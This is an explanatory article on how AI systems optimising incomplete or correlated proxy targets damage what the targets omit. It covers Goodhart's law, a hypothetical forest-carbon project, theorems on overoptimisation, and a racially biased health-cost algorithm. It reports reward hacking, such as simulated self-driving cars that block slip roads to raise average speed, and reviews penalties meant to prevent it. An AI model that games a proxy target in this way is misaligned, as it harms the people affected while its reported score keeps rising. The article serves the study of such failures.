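# Choosing new indicators when an AI system's proxy target proves incomplete

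## Proxy targets, and a forest project that optimises carbon

A proxy target is a measurable quantity that people build an artificial intelligence (AI) system to raise, as a stand-in for what they want from it. For example, a video company that wants satisfied viewers may build its software to raise the number of minutes they watch. The true objective is everything the makers and the people affected care about in the outcome, most of which nobody writes down. For the video company, it includes whether viewers enjoyed what they saw and whether they got enough sleep.

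Software optimises a target by searching a set of options for the one that scores highest on it. The system's makers supply the options (videos to show next, shifts to assign, plots of land to plant) and a formula for scoring them, which engineers call the objective function. If the formula contains only carbon, a pasture and a burial ground that would store the same amount if planted get the same score.

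*Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, a blog post from the Partnership on AI, which Facebook and Google help to fund, describes nearly every AI algorithm as optimisation in this sense. It also gives everyday examples of optimisation going wrong. Software that raises engagement on a social network may feed people clickbait and outrage, a scheduling system that raises efficiency may give workers erratic hours, and a pricing system that raises profit may charge poorer people more for the same product. The fault in each case is in the metric the system's makers chose, not in how the system searches.

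### Why makers use a stand-in

Cost is the most common reason for using a proxy. Schools care about education but measure test scores, and governments care about welfare but measure gross domestic product, because the scores and the national accounts already exist. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) treats this as a trade-off and defines the proxy loss as the difference between the best available outcome and the outcome the proxy leads to. If finding out and pursuing what really matters would cost less than that loss, it is worth doing. If it would cost more, the proxy is the better choice. The rule is hard to apply because anyone who could calculate the loss would already have measured most of the true objective.

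Time is another reason. A school's effect on its pupils' adult lives takes decades to appear, but a system that adjusts its choices every week needs a measure that changes that often. People also sometimes disagree about what they want. Many critics of news recommendation ask for "diverse" results, but the Partnership on AI post points out that they have no agreed definition of diversity, so an engineer has to pick one.

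A system's makers build its proxy target from one or more indicators. An indicator is a measurement that tracks one attribute of the world, with a defined unit, source and schedule. One example is steps per day, measured by a phone's motion sensor and totalled every midnight. People can monitor an indicator on a dashboard for years without harm, but it becomes a proxy target when someone builds a system to increase it.

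### Three kinds of proxy

Proxies can fall short of the true objective in different ways, and Neth distinguishes three.

A subset proxy covers only some of what matters. Step count is a subset proxy for health because it leaves out things like sleep. Someone who walks 12,000 steps a day has an excellent score even if they sleep four hours a night. When makers use a subset proxy as a target, the target is incomplete, and the things it leaves out are its omitted attributes.

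A proxy can also include every relevant factor but combine them too simply. Suppose the true objective is a weighted sum, αx + βy, but nobody knows the weights α and β, so people use x + y. A tenant comparing two flats might give each a mark out of ten for low rent and another for a short commute. Flat A gets 9 and 4 and flat B gets 5 and 7, so A wins by 13 to 12 if she just adds the marks. But if the commute matters three times as much to her as the rent, B is the better choice, by 26 to 21.

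A correlated proxy measures something that tends to go along with what matters but is distinct from it. For example, a tourist might pick the restaurant with the longest queue because he expects good food to attract queues.

The repair depends on the kind of proxy. Measuring sleep as well as steps improves a subset proxy, but a third mark for each flat would not have helped the tenant, who needed better weights. A correlated proxy should be checked to see whether the correlation holds once people start acting on the proxy, because often it does not.

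### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Neither version explains why this happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that produce it in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The wind gauge and cobra examples below come from their paper, and the other two examples come from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents.

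- Regressional: choosing the options with the highest proxy scores also means choosing the ones whose scores err on the high side. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone gets a team that plays worse than its height led him to expect.
- Extremal: pushing the proxy to extreme values leads into conditions where its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for, so damage no longer matches the reading.
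- Causal: raising the proxy directly may do nothing for the goal, because the two moved together for some other reason. Carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.
- Adversarial: people with goals of their own exploit the proxy. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people responded by breeding cobras.

The popular version of Goodhart's law overstates the problem for at least one of these mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that the regressional mechanism is unavoidable, since any inexact measure contains some noise. But in their simple model, where the proxy equals the goal plus random error, selecting for a high proxy still gives a better result on average than not selecting. The coach's tall team is disappointing but probably still better than a team picked at random.

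El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, and in particular on its tail, meaning how often very large gaps occur. Long tails favour the harmful form. Intuitively, if gross errors are rare but not vanishingly so, a search for the highest score in a large enough set will tend to find them. Raising a proxy target past the point where the true objective begins to fall is called overoptimisation.

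The mechanisms also tend to appear at different strengths of optimisation. *Embedded Agency* roughly orders them, from weaker to stronger optimisation, as regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. The extremal mechanism may not appear while optimisation is weak, so a trial that optimises a new target weakly is poor evidence of what stronger optimisation will do.

### The forest project

In *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) describe a case in which a company develops an AI system to pick land for planting trees. The system uses satellite and drone images to estimate how much carbon each area could store, and recommends the areas with the most potential. The company might instead optimise an official statistic, such as forest area as a share of all land.

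Carbon is a sensible target. The paper cites an estimate by Project Drawdown, a climate organisation, that restoring and protecting tropical forests could cut carbon by 61.23 gigatons by 2050. But forests also hold some 80% of land-based species, and many people use the land or help manage it. Local businesses cut timber and farm there, indigenous people may depend on it for hunting and wild plants, conservation groups are concerned with its animals, and officials decide which trees anyone may harvest. A system that ranks land by carbon alone can recommend planting over the habitat of an endangered species or land that an indigenous group uses. It also leaves out local livelihoods and any change in the spread of tropical disease.

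Schiff and colleagues expect that these omissions could also make the project miss its own carbon goal in the long run, because groups whose concerns it leaves out may reject the planting or work against it, causing delays and conflict. So even a company that cares only about carbon would have a reason to look at what its target omits.

The case draws on real forestry work, in which AI systems already predicted carbon storage, identified planting sites and looked for illegal logging. The specific indicators and everything the company does are hypothetical. The case is useful for thinking a problem through, but it is not evidence that any of the remedies work.

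Carbon potential is two kinds of proxy. It is predicted from images, so it is a correlated proxy for the carbon that trees will store. Stored carbon is also only a subset of what people want from the forest. Better images would improve the prediction, but it would still leave out the species and the hunting grounds.

The prediction also has a regressional problem. Suppose the errors in the carbon estimates vary as widely as the real differences between plots, and both follow a bell curve. Then a plot that scores 60 tonnes per hectare above average will, on average, turn out to be only 30 above. The company can correct its forecasts by shrinking high estimates towards the typical value, but that alone will not help it find better plots. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), the post that first set out the four mechanisms, suggests instead using one measure to choose plots and another with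 independent errors, such as a survey on foot, to estimate carbon for the chosen plots.

Forest area, the official alternative, is a fully specified indicator. It is indicator 15.1.1 of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), measured as a percentage of land area. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) is responsible for it and compiles the forest data from country reports every five years. FAO's *SDG indicator metadata* (2023) defines a forest as an area of more than half a hectare with trees over five metres tall and a canopy covering more than 10% of the ground, or with trees able to reach those thresholds. According to FAO's *Indicator 15.1.1* page, the world figure fell from 31.9% in 2000 to 31.2% in 2020.

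This indicator works as a record of how much forest there is, but it would have odd effects as a target. Its definition of forest excludes oil palm plantations and orchards but includes rubberwood and Christmas tree plantations, as well as clear-cut land that should regrow within five years. A company could raise the indicator by planting Christmas trees across a species-rich grassland. The FAO metadata describes the percentage as a "rough proxy" for how far a country is conserving or restoring its forests, and as only partly a measure of how sustainably it manages them.

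### Four possible responses

Once the company knows that its target is incomplete, it has four broad options, and it can combine them.

The project can keep the system's carbon score and add another indicator, such as the number of threatened species on each plot. Schiff and colleagues suggest adding data on tropical disease or natural disasters, either as further targets or as constraints, which are limits that any plan must meet. This suits a subset proxy, as long as someone can measure what is missing. Neth cautions that even a set of proxies may leave out important things that nobody can measure.

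The company can replace the target. If its measure of forest area includes Christmas trees, it may do better to measure surviving native woodland instead. The Partnership on AI post argues that makers should expect to revise their metrics repeatedly, because people learn to game any measure and priorities change. For example, a hospital closure can suddenly make emergency care a community's main concern.

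A company that has no better target can optimise its existing one less aggressively. *Embedded Agency* explains a formal version of this approach, called the quantilizer. It starts from a pool of options that people have reason to trust, such as the plots that experienced foresters would ordinarily propose, and picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction of that pool. Suppose the scores overstate the true worth of plots in the pool by at most 2 points on average. If the system draws from the top tenth, the expected overstatement is at most 2 divided by 0.1, or 20 points, even if all the error is in that tenth. Drawing from the top hundredth raises the limit to 200. The guarantee depends on the quality of the pool and the error estimate, and *Embedded Agency* offers no general way to obtain either.

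Neth discusses a looser version called "chill optimization", which means pursuing the proxy until things start getting worse, then looking for a better proxy. This requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse, not a measurement of how good they are. Neth acknowledges that delayed effects are a problem for this approach. They seem especially awkward for forestry, where the harm from a bad choice of site may not show until years after planting.

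Finally, the company can have people make the decision instead of the system. Schiff and colleagues imagine that the company finds a formula cannot handle species diversity with enough nuance, so it brings the carbon recommendations to a board of the groups concerned, which judges whether each area is suitable. If the board sees only a shortlist ranked by carbon, it can reject a bad plot, but it won't learn about a plot ranked 400th that has modest carbon and no objectors.

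## What happens to the things a target leaves out

A system that optimizes an incomplete target can leave the omitted attributes unchanged, improve them by accident or damage them. Damage is likely when the target and the omitted attributes depend on the same limited supply of land, money or attention, because whatever the system uses for the target is unavailable for the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled this mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They used the model to prove when an incomplete target does harm and to derive a rule for choosing which indicators to include.

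### A model of scarce resources

The model describes the world as a list of numerical attributes that people want more of. A utility function, U, represents the true objective by turning the list into a single figure for how good things are. A constraint function, C, tracks how much of the scarce resource a state of the world uses, and a state is possible only if C is zero or less. Raising any attribute raises both U and C. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

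The makers give the system a target that depends on only some of the attributes. The system then changes the world gradually and, given enough time, brings the target as close as possible to its maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing more about how the system works, so their main results hold for any search method that does this.

Their Theorem 1 shows that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. Suppose the forest company's system has finished maximising carbon and some hunting ground is still left. The system could plant trees on a little more of the hunting ground and raise the carbon score, so it had not finished. The same argument works for any omitted attribute above its minimum.

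The argument works only if every sacrifice frees up resources that can go toward the target. That is plausible for hunting ground, which competes with planting for land, but less so for birds that nest in the planted trees, because driving them out would not store any more carbon. Cases like the birds fall outside the model, which requires C to rise with every attribute. So a company that wants to know which omitted attributes are at risk can start with the ones that compete with its target for the same resource.

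### A recommender worked through

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that ranks posts for users. Its designers care about four things: advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is A + B + C + D. Attention and screen space are limited, which the model represents by capping the sum of the four numbers' squares at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers use A + B as the target.

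Suppose the feed starts in chronological order at (3, 3, 6, 6), with plenty of diversity and well-being, and that no attribute can fall below 0. The squares add up to 90, so the system can at first raise revenue and engagement without reducing diversity or well-being. After that, it has to reduce them to go further, and for the table, we assume it reduces both equally.

| Stage | A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Target | Utility |
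|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Spare resource used up | 3.74 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| Peak | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Past the peak | 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| Back to starting utility | 6.68 | 2.32 | 13.36 | 18 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Utility eventually falls because resource use grows with the square of each quantity. Raising revenue from 3 to 4 uses 7 units of the resource, but raising it from 6 to 7 uses 13. Beyond the peak in utility, the system gives up more than a point of diversity or well-being for each point it adds to revenue or engagement. Nobody who watches only the target will see this overoptimisation, because the target rises by 41% between the peak and the end while utility falls by 29%.

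Choosing a different pair of attributes doesn't help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted every possible pair, and in each case utility eventually fell below where it started. With the numbers above, utility ends at 14.14 for any pair. Even with three of the four attributes in the target, it ends at 17.32, which is still worse than leaving the feed alone. Adding a third indicator prevents most of the damage, but the feed ends up better than it began only if the system stops early or the target covers all four attributes.

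Neth points out that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found curves similar in shape to this one when they trained systems against a simplified model of the reward.

### When the loss has no limit

In the recommender example, the lower bounds limit the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 covers cases where attributes can fall much further. The recommender example cannot illustrate this because its resource use depends on squared scores, so a very negative diversity score would use up resource instead of freeing it. Neth gives a simpler example of such a case.

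Neth considers two features, happiness x and beauty y, with utility x + y and the constraint that 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. If neither can fall below 0 and the target is happiness alone, the system ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0, where utility is 4.25. If beauty can instead fall as low as −10, happiness rises only to 4.32 and utility drops to −5.68. The system gives up ten points of beauty for 0.07 points of happiness because the target includes only happiness.

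Theorem 2 generalises this. For any chosen level of utility, however low, fully optimising the target will bring utility down to that level or below it if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete target if and only if the problem meets a condition called compactness. Loosely, compactness means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level.

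Compactness tends to hold when each further increase in a good thing adds less value or uses more resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it holds under three conditions: each attribute contributes separately to utility and to resource use, the utility gained per unit of resource falls towards zero as the attribute grows, and each unit increase in an attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resource. Many practical problems look roughly like this. But the theorem describes only where optimisation ends up and puts no limit on how long that takes, so a company could meet all three conditions and still gain from an incomplete target for years.

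### Choosing indicators by sensitivity

The same model can help identify which attributes to put in the target. The sensitivity of an attribute is how much utility one more unit of resource would add if the system used it on that attribute now. For attribute i at level sᵢ, this is ∂U/∂sᵢ divided by ∂C/∂sᵢ, or the utility gained from a small increase in the attribute divided by the resource that the increase uses.

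In the recommender example, a quantity at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). Revenue and engagement start at 3, with a sensitivity of 0.167, while diversity and well-being start at 6, with a sensitivity of 0.083. If the system moves one unit of resource from diversity to revenue, diversity falls by 0.08 and revenue rises by 0.16, so revenue and engagement belong in the target. When all four quantities are at 5, each has a sensitivity of 0.1 and no exchange helps. By the time revenue and engagement are at 6 and diversity and well-being are at 3.74, the first pair has a sensitivity of 0.083 and the second 0.134, so the designers should now target diversity and well-being.

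Leaving an attribute out of the target can be right at launch and wrong later, even if nobody's values have changed. If a district has far more hunting ground than anyone uses, the forest company loses little by ignoring it. But each season of planting makes the remaining ground scarcer, so each further loss matters more.

Theorem 3 gives conditions under which the rule is guaranteed to work. If the designers put the attributes with the highest sensitivities into the target, value them as the true objective does, and treat the omitted attributes as fixed at their present levels, then any change that raises the target also raises utility within some distance of the present state. This holds provided the system reaches each score without changing any attribute more than it has to.

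A wasteful system could destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and its score would still go up. Proposition 3 shows that if the designers have to plan for the worst such system, the best they can do is switch it off immediately.

Proposition 4 extends the guarantee over time. The designers review the state of the world at regular intervals and reset the target to whichever attributes are then most sensitive. Utility keeps rising as long as the system cannot move the state of the world, between reviews, beyond the distance within which Theorem 3 holds. A system that changes the world twice as fast therefore needs reviews twice as often. The designers must also remain able to change the target or turn the system off.

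The process can still stall before it reaches the best state. Suppose the target can include only two attributes and the system takes everything it needs from diversity, leaving well-being at 6. At (4.62, 4.62, 4.62, 6), three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, and no pair of them is a better choice than another. The guarantee no longer holds there, and utility is 19.86 instead of 20.

To guarantee the best state, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also hold the omitted attributes constant. On its own, this is safe but limited. With diversity and well-being held at 6, the recommender can only use up the spare resource, and utility stops at 19.48. Proposition 5 combines this safeguard with regular reviews, where the designers target the most and least sensitive attributes and the system keeps the others fixed. From (3, 3, 6, 6), the system might first balance revenue against diversity, bringing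 both to 5.24. Balancing engagement against well-being then brings those two to 4.74 and utility to 19.97. Two more rounds bring all four attributes to 5.

Theorem 3 and the guarantees built on it assume compactness, a concave U and a convex C. Concavity and convexity roughly mean that further units of an attribute add no more value than earlier ones and require at least as many resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a system avoid affecting a large and partly unknown set of attributes. In practice, the forest company could probably fence off only the hunting grounds it knew about.

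### Neth's objections

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for deciding when a target does harm, partly because it is too weak. In the happiness and beauty example, suppose both are bounded at 0. If the world starts at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, maximising happiness lowers utility to 4.25, and people are worse off. If it starts at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, maximising happiness leads to the same end state, and people are slightly better off. Compactness holds in both cases, so knowing that it holds isn't enough to decide whether a company should run the system or leave things as they are.

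In another way compactness is too strong, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. For example, someone could squeeze x + y onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing how the states rank. The system would still drive beauty to its minimum and miss the best state, but the new utility function would fail the compactness test.

Neth proposes two conditions instead. Minimal Balance holds if, in every state with the highest possible utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. Full optimisation pushes all omitted attributes to their minimum, so it then misses the best state. The condition is modest but doesn't always hold. In Neth's example, utility is x + 2y, and 2^(x+3) + 2^y can be at most 20. The feature x adds utility, but raising it requires lowering y so much that the best plan leaves x at its minimum of 0. Optimising y alone leads to the same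 plan, so an incomplete target can still produce the best outcome.

Actual Balance is a stronger condition. It holds if some omitted attribute is now above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. Full optimisation then leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The recommender meets this condition at (3, 3, 6, 6) because utility is now 18 and could be at most 17.32 if diversity fell to 0. If the feed had started at (3, 3, 4, 4), with a utility of 14, it would not have met the condition, and fully optimising A + B would have raised utility slightly, to 14.14.

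Actual Balance looks more useful to a company than compactness, since people can check it without agreeing on any numbers, only by ranking possible states against the present one. The forest company could ask the people who hunt on the land whether losing all of it would be worse than today, however much carbon the project stored. If they say yes, and the company counts their loss as decisive, it should not let the system maximize stored carbon.

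Neth also objects to choosing indicators by sensitivity. Different attributes become the most sensitive as the world changes, so the makers would have to be able to measure all of them, and if they could, Neth writes, "it's not clear why we should use proxies at all". Calculating a sensitivity also means measuring how utility responds, and people use proxies because they cannot measure utility. Proposition 5 is also difficult to apply because nobody can confirm that an attribute is constant without measuring it.

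This seems to show that a company could not follow the propositions as an exact procedure. It is a weaker objection to the rough idea. To choose attributes for the target, the makers need to know which ones rank highest, and people can often tell what they are running short of before anyone has measured it. But someone would still have to express that shortage as a number before a system could target it, and the makers would have to decide how much weight to give each number.

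### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's preferred alternative is chill optimization, in which the makers stop when things get worse and look for a better target. They don't need to know any sensitivities to do this.

In exchange, the system's makers lose the guarantees. Utility may fall as soon as the system starts, in which case they stop it after a small loss, and the next target may not bring them to the best state.

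The decline may be hard to notice because the utility curve is nearly flat around its peak. In the recommender example, when the target rises from 10 to 11, utility falls only from 20 to 19.89. A survey of users would be unlikely to detect that drop of about half a percent, while the target has risen by 10%. By the time utility has fallen by half a point, the target has reached about 12, which looks like further improvement.

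Neth also points out that utility can fall because of a natural disaster or because hostile people are making things worse, even while the system is helping. A company that stopped its planting after a drought killed wildlife might be abandoning a good target. Conversely, a good year for farming could hide the harm that the planting does to local livelihoods. The people in charge must also be free to stop, which laws or contracts may prevent, and the system must let them turn it off.

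### Targets that only go along with what matters

The recommender's target includes part of the true objective, but a correlated proxy may include none of it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) worked out in *Correlated Proxies* how far a system can optimize such a proxy before the correlation breaks down.

They study reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a high reward. They start from a base policy, an existing way of behaving such as ordinary human driving. They call a proxy reward correlated if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. The two rewards can differ by any amount in situations that hardly ever occur under that policy. They define reward hacking as what happens when a system optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy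 did.

One example is a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The true goal is short journeys and the proxy is average speed, and the two go together when people drive normally. The self-driving cars, optimised for average speed, blocked the slip roads onto the motorway. Average speed rose because traffic already on the motorway moved freely, while the cars on the slip roads stood still. Human drivers hardly ever block slip roads this way, so the correlation in ordinary traffic did not reveal the problem.

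Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much the true reward improves:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new mix of situations and actions departs from the old one. Suppose foresters have been planting half their trees on pasture and half on heath, and the system moves to three quarters on pasture. Pasture is then 1.5 times as common as before and heath 0.5 times, so χ² is 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 − 1, or 0.25. Suppose also that the average carbon score rises by 0.4 standard deviations. If the score's correlation with the true worth of a plot is 0.8, the part of the formula after the minus sign is 0.3, and true worth rises by at least 0.125 standard deviations. If the correlation is only 0.5, that part is 0.43 and the lower limit is negative,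 so the company isn't guaranteed any gain.

The formula applies only if the system stays within situations that sometimes occur under the base policy. It doesn't cover planting on wetland if foresters never plant there.

Laidlaw and colleagues applied this by having the system maximise the proxy reward minus a penalty for departing from the base policy, a technique called regularisation. The penalty needs to be larger when the correlation is weaker. They tested the method in simulators, and results from three of them appear below. In the pandemic simulator, the system sets lockdown rules, and its proxy omits the political damage they cause. In the glucose simulator, the system gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and its proxy gives more weight to the cost of insulin than to their health. The figures are true rewards, and higher is better.

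| Simulator | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty for departing from the base policy, every system did far worse than that policy. With the penalty, the traffic and glucose systems achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought, while the pandemic system achieved only 11%. Staying close to existing practice therefore protected against the faults of all three proxies, but it also prevented most of the possible benefit in the pandemic simulator.

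These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers used the true reward to find the best penalty strength, and real developers don't have the true reward. The system still did well over a fairly wide range of strengths, however. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that the method can't always deliver an improvement. In some problems a better policy exists, but the lower limit never rises above zero. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, training the system against the worst case among all proxies with a given correlation. In its experiments, this gave better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

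The choice of what to penalise also matters. Chatbot developers usually penalise a model for choosing different actions from the base policy. In the glucose simulator, a system could give slightly less insulin each time and leave patients far outside the healthy range, even though each action hardly changed. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalised differences from the base policy in patients' condition as well as in the system's actions. A forest company that limits how much each year's plan may differ from the foresters' plan could have the same problem, because small differences add up over twenty years.

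### Errors that do no harm

Some faults in a target never affect the outcome. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows this for language models trained by policy gradient. This method makes an answer more likely if it scores above the model's current average, with a larger effect on answers the model already gives often.

A scoring error is harmless if the correct score and the wrong one are both below average. If the average is 0.5, an answer that deserves 0.3 but gets 0.1 becomes less likely either way. An error is also harmless if the model almost never gives the answer, since training barely affects it, but only for a while. In Shang and colleagues' proof, the answer has to be exponentially rarer the longer training goes on for the error to stay harmless. This fits the traffic example, where strong optimisation led the cars to behaviour that ordinary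 driving almost never produces.

An error in the scores can even help training. Shang and colleagues ran a small simulation in which the correct score was 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for all others. When the mediocre answer was much more common than the best one at the start, training with the correct scores made the model settle on the mediocre answer for a long time. When they wrongly scored the mediocre answer −1, the model went straight to the best one.

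A similar effect appeared when a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, was trained to follow two instructions at once. Giving half credit for each instruction sometimes led the model to learn only the easier one, while giving credit only for following both could teach it both. This happened when one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, though in some such cases half credit worked better. A target that gives partial credit is therefore not always safer than a strict one.

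Harmless errors are hard to identify in advance. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models, which are programs that score answers, and tried to predict which of these reward models would give the best results. Their measure, which ignores errors that are probably harmless, usually predicted the results better than the standard measure of accuracy. But its correlation with the results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The theory behind it also covers only a single prompt and a simplified model.

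The forest system scores every plot and recommends the highest, rather than learning by policy gradient, so a rare but large overestimate is dangerous from the start. Errors well below the cut-off are mostly harmless. If the system scores a car park at 5 tonnes per hectare instead of 0, nobody will plant trees there. If the company can afford only a few field surveys, it should start with the plots the system recommends, then check some just below the cut-off in case the system has underrated them.

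## Signs that a target is incomplete

A target can keep rising while the true objective falls, so a team needs information from outside the target to find an omitted attribute. The usual accuracy test doesn't provide this, because it compares the model's predictions with the same target. The best-known case in which researchers had outside information comes from American health care.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

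Many American hospitals run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used commercial program. It used a year of insurance claims data, including diagnoses, medicines, age and sex but not race, to predict what each patient's care would cost the following year. Hospitals treated that prediction as a measure of need. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered the rest of the top 45%.

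Outside researchers can rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but these researchers had the algorithm's inputs, target and scores, along with medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

The algorithm predicted cost well for both groups. Among patients with a median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

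The score was a much worse guide to illness. At the score where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a gap of 26.3%. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

The gap arose because hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Every patient in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, including transport, work, childcare, discrimination and distrust of doctors. Untreated illness adds nothing to costs, so a cost target omits it.

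To see how this gap affected places on the programme, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also trained three new predictors on the hospital's own data, changing only the label, the quantity a model learns to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients that each predictor scored highest. Avoidable cost here means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays.

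| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share. The share was still below the simulation's 46.5%, probably in part because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, while the predictor had to forecast them from the previous year's claims.

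Review by doctors made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those the hospital enrolled. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the most predicted illness. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, so doctors were not responsible for the whole result. Still, it suggests that a review board may not make up for a forest company's carbon-only ranking.

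The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the maker hoped to include such changes in a later version. The study calculated this reduction from scores in a dataset and did not measure whether anyone received better care as a result.

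### What followed, to 2026

The study did not name the algorithm, and eight large insurers, two hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment for Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. New York regulators soon identified it as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's Optum division, and told the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it. According to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), UnitedHealth replied that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The researchers had also found that the model predicted cost well, but they objected to using cost to decide who needed care.

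In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) prohibited discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", which include paper flowcharts as well as software. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* also requires hospitals and other covered bodies to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or similar traits. The 2019 algorithm used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to identify it, but a list of inputs would not have revealed the fault in its label. Covered bodies had until May 2025 to comply. By then, according to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*, changed priorities and a reorganisation at HHS had made its enforcement plans less clear.

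Developers of certified health software also had to supply details of their predictive tools in what regulators call a model card. In December 2025 the HHS office for health technology proposed dropping this requirement. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Scrutiny of UnitedHealth had meanwhile moved to a different use of algorithms, in decisions about which care to cover. Senator Blumenthal's *Letter from Ranking Member Blumenthal to UHC* (2025) addresses this use.

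Researchers responded with checklists for finding bias in predictive models. But *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* points out that there is still no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking models already in use. So a hospital or a forest company has to design its own checks.

### Four checks

The first check is to compare the target with an outcome that the system was never trained to predict, as the researchers did with illness. The forest company could compare carbon scores with the number of bird species on each plot, or with what families earn from the land. These figures should come from a different source than the carbon scores. If the company estimates carbon and bird species from the same satellite images, an error in the images could make the two estimates agree.

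*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have cleared the cost model. That is probably true of a check on whether the model predicts spending. But comparing a measure with the thing it stands for is also a conventional check, and here it exposed the fault. The difficulty is choosing the right outcome for the comparison.

Even with the right outcome, a comparison across all cases can hide a gap between groups. Cost and illness are highly correlated overall, and the gap appeared only when the researchers separated the results by race. So the team should also break results down by group and place, and compare cases with equal scores. Average scores alone would have been misleading here, because Black patients scored only slightly higher than White patients (52nd percentile against 50th) but had more chronic conditions (an average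 of 1.9 against 1.2).

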